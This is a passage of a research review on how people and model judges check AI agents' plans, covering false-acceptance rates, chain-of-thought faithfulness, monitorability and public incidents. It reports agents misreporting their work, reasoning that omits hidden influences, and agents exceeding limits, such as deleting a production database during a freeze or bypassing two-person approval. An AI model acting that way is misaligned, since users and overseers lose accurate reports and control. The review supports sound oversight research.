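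The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the false acceptance rate was 46% both times. Overall accuracy rose only because people accepted all 24 right results with the new interface, compared with 22 with the ordinary log. With the usual correction for extreme rates, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, but this apparently large gain comes from only two answers.

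The list of requirements and assumptions did not help people catch more errors in this sample, and those who missed errors were more confident that they were right. With the new interface, people were even more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one, so those who missed one had little reason to check further.

Other parts of the interface, rather than the assumptions, may have caused this. The interface also put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. One participant said the ticks made the system look 100% confident. To isolate the effect of the assumptions, an experiment would have to add them without the ticks, highlights and links.

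The study also gave participants little chance to use assumptions for their main benefit, which is checking whether an answer fits their own situation. Each question had one accepted answer, so it didn't matter whether a participant lived in Washington State. Half the participants said assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study. Three disagreed with some of the listed assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own.

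Finally, participants reviewed finished work, with a log and screenshots showing what the agent had found. Before a plan runs, some assumptions are still unresolved. For example, the agent may not yet know whether the aquarium charges residents a different price, so it can't list residency as something that affects the cost.

### Showing what would change

An assumption is easier to judge when the user can see what difference it makes. For example, "This assumes that you are not a Washington resident" sounds like a formality to a user who doesn't know that residents pay a different price. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of showing such differences with 48 people who knew some statistics.

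Participants estimated the answers to two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, then estimated again after seeing AI-generated analyses of real data. For one question, they saw a single analysis, with its main choices and the reasons for them. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses and their results side by side, each based on different but defensible choices. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result.

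The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{estimate after} - \text{estimate before}}{\text{result shown} - \text{estimate before}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. When people saw several analyses, the weight was about 0.28 lower, and they spent over two minutes longer and reported more mental effort. Showing nine analyses had little advantage over showing three.

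The people who saw a single analysis could already read its choices and the reasons for them. But few suggested a specific alternative when asked what they would try next. Across the whole study, only six people named a particular variable or statistical model to try. So stating a choice may not be enough to make people think of other options.

The experiment could not show whether people found more errors, because every analysis was defensible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treated the middle result as a reference point, not as the truth. They also showed only extreme results in the single-analysis condition, which made the benefit of seeing alternatives as large as possible. Still, alternatives would be easy to add to a travel plan. For example, an agent that proposes the coach to the airport could add that the tram would be faster if it is running.

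### When a stated assumption can help

A list of assumptions exposes an error only if the faulty assumption is on it, the user notices it there, and she can tell that it is false. The chance of catching the error is therefore

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{listed}) \times P(\text{judged false} \mid \text{noticed})$$

If these probabilities were 70%, 50% and 80%, the user would catch 28% of such errors. Making the list longer raises the first probability but may lower the second, so a designer who measures only completeness could make the list worse for users without realising.

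Some errors are unlikely to appear on any list of a plan's assumptions. In the third Magentic-UI study, the agent reported that no film met a set of criteria, although one did. An agent that overlooks a film will not list the film's absence as an assumption. It could write "this assumes my search was complete", but that is too general to check. Several participants worried about sources the agent had not consulted. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been thorough.

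Displaying an assumption is not enough to make users notice it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this kind of problem by having participants rate a statement's accuracy before and after reading a language model's response that disputed it. The responses varied in how indirectly they disagreed and whether they mixed disagreement with agreement. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. Users could miss a visa warning in the same way if it comes in the middle of a friendly paragraph about the hotel. One Magentic-UI participant suggested putting the most important assumptions first.

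Users need the right page to judge an assumption about a fact on a website. A plain link may not be enough, because it often loses the agent's filters and search terms. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a system that picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them with those settings in place. A user can then see, for instance, that the agent searched for flats in the wrong city.

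Zhang and colleagues examined 96 agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their system found 86% of the relevant pages, so it would sometimes leave out the page with the error. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort of checking. The researchers measured those savings on tasks that people completed correctly, so the savings don't show whether the system helped anyone catch an error they would otherwise have missed.

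When only the user has the information, the agent can ask her instead of stating an assumption. A question is harder to overlook than a line in a list, and she can answer it without realising that anything is wrong. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably all at once. Spreadsheet users also answered nearly all of the questions that an agent asked before it started work. But too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating the task, and the agent can ask only about uncertainties it has recognised. An agent buying aquarium tickets could reasonably ask about residency before it pays, but just state that it assumed a weekday visit if the price is the same every day.

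## Tests without human participants: automated judges and faithfulness checks

Experiments with people are small because each participant can read only a few plans, while tests on models alone can cover thousands of cases. In some model-only tests, a language model acts as the reviewer, and researchers measure whether explanations make it approve wrong answers. Others test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reports what actually produced an answer or plan. Neither kind measures how well people catch plan errors, but both matter to users. A company can have a model screen plans before users see them, and users may read an explanation as a record of the agent's real reasons.

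### Explanations and model judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image (such as a chart or a medical scan), a question about it and a proposed answer, then rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini produced the answers, 84 of them right and 96 wrong.

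The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied the text beside them. Some of the judges' prompts included a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, or the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer. Others included that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or threats. The controls were a text so generic that it would suit any image and reasoning about a different question.

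| Text beside the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Original reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning about another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

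When answers came with a supporting explanation, the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. Deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification, and the most rhetorical techniques worked no better than the least rhetorical. Judges also accepted more right answers, so the explanations mainly shifted their response bias towards acceptance. Changes in sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, were well within chance. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so that measure alone would have hidden the rise in accepted wrong answers.

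The empty text made judges slightly stricter. To make these models more likely to accept an answer, the text therefore had to support that particular answer, not just sound thoughtful. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fluency theory, at least for models.

The averages conceal a large difference between models. The eight open-weight judges, whose developers let anyone download them, rejected about 20 points fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations. Among the six proprietary judges the average fall was only about 2 to 5 points, because four became more lenient and two became stricter:

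- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 64% to 68% with one. The empty text moved its bias by about the same amount, so it seems to have paid little attention to the arguments. The change is also small, at two to six answers out of 96.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to between 34% and 39%, and its d′ rose by 0.2 to 0.5. But d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contains nothing to learn from. On a second set of images, explanations did make Luna accept more wrong answers.

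The proprietary judges ran with their reasoning set as low as the provider allowed, which may have made them easier to mislead. But even when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

### Judges as substitutes for people, and judges as screeners

The judges' shift towards acceptance resembles the one in the experiments with people, but it is not evidence about people. With plain justifications, one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 40 points and another's rose by 10, so a prediction about users would depend on which judge was chosen. The causes may also differ, because a model processes the whole explanation every time, while a traveller may skip it, check a timetable or worry about her money. Before using a judge in place of users, researchers would have to show that it approves the same wrong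 plans as people do, with and without explanations.

A judge's mistakes affect users directly when the judge is part of the product. Suppose a model screens 2,000 plans, of which 100 are wrong, and passes them at the average rates in the table. Given only the plans, it passes 58 wrong ones and 1,457 right ones. Given plain justifications as well, it passes 70 wrong ones and 1,661 right ones. In both cases about 4% of the plans that reach the user are wrong, compared with 5% without screening, so hiding the justifications makes the judge stricter but barely changes the share of wrong plans that users receive.

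Adding an automated judge to the user's own check also helps less if the same explanations mislead both. Suppose the judge passes 70% of wrong plans and the user accepts 55%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.70 × 0.55, or about 39%, of wrong plans get past both. If every wrong plan that would fool the user also fools the judge, 55% get past both, the same as with no judge.

An agent that reviews its own plans may be an especially poor screener. GPT-5.4 mini, which had produced the wrong answers, rejected only 17.7% of them even without explanations, the lowest rate among the 14 judges. Cai and colleagues also tried instructions that might make judges more careful. Telling judges to be conservative worked best on average, but it raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the model they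 use.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check coding agents' claims about their work against logs of what they had done. They compared its verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims that simple rules could not settle. Although it had the relevant log entries, the model accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims (59%), along with 29 of the 36 supported ones (81%), a d′ of about 0.6. Unsupported claims in the sample included "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent had run no tests. This result is also a reason for caution about plan benchmarks that use a model as judge.

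### How often reasoning text omits an influence

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). A model that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

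Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Similarly, a travel-planning agent might choose a hotel because its memory contains an earlier booking there, then explain that the hotel is close to the meeting.

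These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the later study, almost twice its earlier score. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The results are good evidence that reasoning text often omits an influence, but they are not good evidence of how often it does so in general.

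A cruder comparison in the same study may be more relevant to approval screens. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what users normally see. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it could also arise because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a plan explanation written as part of the final answer may omit an influence that appears in the reasoning text.

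Unfaithful reasoning can occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions, for instance by checking whether models justified logically contradictory answers. It found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

All these models are older than the best current agents, and the newest agents may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning its reasoning text is less useful for detecting bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its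 reasoning remains legible. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five indicators, including scores on a set of faithfulness tests, and found that none of the three leading developers publishes all five.

### Faithfulness and finding errors

An unfaithful explanation can still expose an error if it contains claims that the user can check. Suppose an agent picks a Lisbon hotel because it came first in the search results, but tells the traveller it picked the hotel because it is a ten-minute walk from the meeting. If a map shows that the walk takes forty minutes, the traveller has found an error. A faithful explanation can also leave an error undetected. If the agent truthfully says it chose a flight because a timetable shows it landing at 18:40, and the timetable is out of date, the traveller has no reason to doubt the plan.

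Faithfulness becomes essential when the problem is the agent's reason for a choice. For example, an agent might choose a hotel because a web page contained an instruction to recommend it. The hotel could be adequate and every statement in the explanation could be true, so the user would not find the problem by checking facts and would need to know why the agent chose the hotel.

A faithful explanation should also help her predict what the agent will do next time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and one other detail. Five other models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

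$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer. So explanations carry information about how a model decides. However, 5% to 15% of them misled all five predictors. In one, GPT-5.2 explained that it let a car continue straight into four men on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it swerved into the men.

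The predictors were models, so people might learn more or less from the same text. The test also measures whether an explanation helps predict a decision, not whether the decision is right. A user could learn from an explanation that her agent always picks the cheapest hotel and still not notice that the one it picked has stairs she needs to avoid.

### Whether agents do what their plans describe

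Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. Over a single step, agents mostly do what they announce. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decision at the end of a model's reasoning with the action it took next. A program that searched the free text for the decision found mismatches 26.4% of the time for one model and 22.0% for another, but it had often picked out an option that the model had mentioned and rejected. When the models wrote their decision in a labelled field, the mismatch rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

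Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, found that a plan's wording strongly affects an agent's first lookup. They gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which information to look up first, such as hotel ratings or hotel prices. Switching the priority changed the chance of a given first lookup by 67 to 99 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna on retail tasks, the rates of looking up record A first were:

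| Plan given to the agent | Looked up A first |
|---|---|
| A first | 91% |
| No plan | 85% |
| B first | 0.3% |

The agent was already inclined to start with A, so a researcher who only removed the A-first plan would see a change of six points and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores plans. That inclination depended on the screen order as much as on the task, since reversing the list of records could almost eliminate it.

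The effect on results was much less clear. In 1,080 complete runs, having a plan changed success rates by −19.4 to +8.3 points, and no change on the retail and airline tasks was distinguishable from zero. On airline tasks, Gemini always made the first lookup that the plan specified, yet succeeded only 31% to 33% of the time, about the same as without a plan. Because the researchers supplied the plans as instructions, the experiment shows that agents respond to plan text, but not that a plan an agent writes for a user accurately predicts its actions.

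For plans that agents wrote themselves, the best evidence comes from coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared stated plans with action logs in 2,646 real sessions and found that agents abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps on average. The figure is approximate. It is probably inflated because the model that extracted the plans invented about a fifth of the steps in a checked sample. But the comparison used only six broad types of action, so an agent that edited the wrong file would still count as following a plan to edit a file. Some departures may also have followed new instructions from the developer.

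Leaving the plan can be the right choice. Sessions that departed further from the plan were no more likely to need later correction by the developer (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). An agent that finds a flight sold out should change the plan, but the traveller's approval of the original flight does not cover the replacement.

Agents also depart from plans they are given. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs, in most cases with instructions to follow a set plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the step of reproducing the bug, especially on easier problems. Another model kept reproducing the bug before fixing it, even when the plan put the fix first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, which suggests that agents partly lose track of the plan.

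*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) found a possible sign of this inside a model. Mehta and Datta replayed the same actions with and without the earlier exchange about the plan and compared the model's internal states. In Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, the difference fell to about a quarter of its size between the first and second actions after planning. This does not prove that the model stopped using the plan, since the actions already taken may carry the same information.

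Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports are least helpful when the agents depart from their plans. Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but the further an agent strayed, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55). Reports also mentioned only about one action in eleven. To check whether an agent carried out the approved plan, a user needs the log or a program that compares the log with the plan.

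## Surveys, user accounts and logs from deployed agents

Outside the laboratory, people review plans for their own projects, sometimes many in a day, and are affected by the results. Developers' logs record what these users approve, and forum posts, surveys and incident databases describe what went wrong. These sources show that failures occur and how people respond to them, but they rarely show whether a plan was right when someone approved it.

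### How often users approve plans

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They reject only 3% of permission prompts, in which the agent asks to take a single action, such as running a command. (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, put approval of these prompts at 93%.)

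He and colleagues' participants, by contrast, distrusted only about 13% of the plans they saw. Developers know their own projects and have views on how the work should go, and turning a plan down may cost them little more than a sentence of feedback. They may therefore be better at finding errors than paid participants, or just harder to please. Anthropic does not report how many plans were wrong or why users rejected them. Each of these invented cases produces the same approval rate of 61%:

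| Invented case | Wrong plans | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans are often wrong, and users catch most errors | 40% | 90% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Plans are mostly right, and rejections have nothing to do with errors | 5% | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| Plans are mostly right, and users reject both errors and plans they dislike | 5% | 64% | 4% | 2.1 |

If only 5% of plans are wrong, users must have rejected about 36% of the correct plans, even if they caught every error. Some of those rejections would be sensible, since reading a plan can remind a developer of a requirement she forgot to mention.

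To tell these cases apart, a developer could have experts judge a random sample of plans without knowing what the users decided, then calculate how often users accepted correct plans and how often they accepted wrong ones. The sample has to be large when errors are rare. Estimating the second rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 wrong plans, which means sampling about 7,700 plans if 5% are wrong. Reading times, edits and users' reasons for rejecting plans would be easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a quick approval can be reasonable when the work is easy to undo.

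Other published data are less informative about how well users review plans. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) announced that companies can track adoption of plan mode and engagement with it, but these metrics don't measure the quality of review. A count of plans carried out may also overstate approvals. In *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply describes a known issue in which the agent keeps working after the approval prompt times out.

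### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic has data on permission prompts that contained a known error. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, so 86% wrongly accepted it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, since people who repaired plans for teams of agents also checked less as they tired. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

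The false acceptance rate happens to match the one for He and colleagues' flawed plans, but these testers were judging one-line commands and had no project of their own to protect. They may not have been approving blindly. If they rejected ordinary prompts as rarely as real users do, their d′ was about 0.8, with a very strong bias towards approval.

Anthropic used the result to argue for its own product, an automated check that replaces most permission prompts. The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The 116 commands it missed were also harder for testers, who caught 6 of them (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers' review to the check would therefore have raised the total caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

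Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions using the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their tasks could explain part of the gap.

Many users already skip some of this review. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users (about 9% versus 5%), so they may be supervising the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance.

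OpenAI has made a similar change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether the first may act outside its permitted area. As people are asked to approve fewer individual actions, the plan may become the main thing they review.

### Objections after the work is done

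In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified the messages. The users were often reacting to code they could read or run, and might not have noticed the same faults in a plan.

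The study's security scan also helps interpret its acceptance figures. Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions users saved. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could mean better code or less scrutiny. The scan is evidence of less scrutiny, since code from those sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people and agents wrote together. However, the projects may have differed, and people may hand over whole tasks when security matters less.

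### Failures that users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect. They left out complaints that an agent could not solve a problem. They developed 23 categories by reading posts, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 apply them to the full collection. In a check on 95 posts, about 95% of the model's labels were right, but it found only about two thirds of the failures.

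The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The table gives the three most common types and two others that bear on plans.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from an agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported its own actions | 10.3% |
| Produced an unexpected plan, such as a needlessly complicated one | 1.8% |

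The low figure for planning may understate how often plans are wrong, because the researchers excluded failures of ability and because a user who approves a faulty plan without noticing the fault may later report only the damage. One account describes a successful review, in which a user spent a long time on a plan that kept adding unnecessary parts, including a new email service when one already existed.

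When agents misreport what they did, users find it harder to learn from their approvals. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it reported updating. A user who relies on such reports will believe that the plans she approved worked, so she gets none of the feedback that made the students in Jones and colleagues' study warier.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read five short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to expect the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and misreported work was among the serious, hard-to-notice types. The survey did not measure how often failures went unnoticed.

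People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. This may be because people can only report failures they noticed. Memory is also a problem, since only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure before reading the scenarios. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03), so the shares in the table don't estimate how often failures happen.

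### First-time users

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial products, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each participant did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The tasks were deliberately simple, and participants mostly completed them.

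Several problems came from the agent's wrong assumptions about the user. "It doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it", one participant said. A participant who asked for a presentation about bats got slides with many pictures and little text, as if she were an expert. Another received travel advice suited to a first-time flyer. A third complained that the agent had not asked whether the hotel room should have one bed or two.

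Participants noticed these errors in the finished work. A line such as "this assumes you know the subject well" might have revealed the problem with the bat slides earlier. But participants also struggled with the amount of text the agents produced. Some wanted regular updates and others wanted only the result. Both groups found the logs hard to follow because important steps were buried in dense, uniform text, where a stated assumption would also be easy to miss.

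Users also had trouble when the agents gave them too little information. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had failed. One participant did notice that Manus had recommended courses that do not exist. Shome and colleagues did not plant errors, so their study has no false acceptance rate to compare with the rates from laboratory studies.

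### Public incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases. Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots. An incident could fall into several categories:

- In 261 incidents (38%), the agent went beyond what the user understood she had asked for.
- In 152 (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.
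- In 38 (5%), users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next.

The counts cover only what reached the databases, so they don't measure how common each failure is. They also provide little evidence about approved plans, because the cases that Wang and colleagues describe mostly involve actions that users had forbidden or had not expected. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. In another case, a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared while Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop, and the user could not see which files it was removing.

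An approval step can fail without anyone misjudging a plan. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the usual requirement for two people to approve a production change. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may also skip an approval step, that the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or that people may approve requests without properly reviewing them.

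It is hard to find well-documented cases in which someone read a faulty plan and approved it, and the plan then failed when carried out as written. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because incident reports focus on the damage and seldom include what the user saw beforehand. A bad approval could easily be recorded as a mistake by the agent alone.

### Picking out the decisions to check

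Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a language-model monitor can find the decisions a user should check in the record of a long agent run. Their method first groups the record into requests, actions and responses, and links each to the original text. The monitor then reads this organised version and cites evidence for each decision it flags.

In one test, the researchers used 100 coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They showed the monitor only what came before the objection. Averaged over eight models, the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 51% of sessions with the plain record and 56% with the organised version. For three of the models, the average with the plain record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

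Real users supplied the objections, but the test scored the monitors, not how people performed with the monitors' findings. It also covered only decisions that users had eventually questioned, so finding an error that every user had missed did not raise a monitor's score.

The researchers also tried the method in OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five research tasks. In one, the plan did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found) mattered more. With the added review, Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. Without it, Codex did not raise the issue. The example shows that a review can prompt an agent to ask about an unstated assumption before work starts, but five selected cases cannot show how often this would happen.

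### Whether the explanation's wording matters

None of these studies compared users who saw a polished explanation of a plan with users who saw a plain explanation of the same plan, so they cannot show that fluent wording caused anyone to approve a bad plan. Users might instead have approved it because they were tired, because earlier plans had succeeded, or because they expected to be able to undo the work. Even if logs showed that users approve well-explained plans more often, those might also be better plans.

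The closest comparison from a deployed product is an automated reviewer, the program that checks Claude Code's actions. According to Anthropic, it reads the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's prose or tool results. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not persuade the program to approve an action. Restoring both the prose and the tool results made the program worse at judging 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted.

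That result is consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that justifications make many model judges accept more wrong answers, although the tool results may have caused the harm. Designers can't hide the agent's prose from users so easily, because the plan is usually text that the agent wrote. But they could show the steps first and let the user reveal the reasons afterwards.
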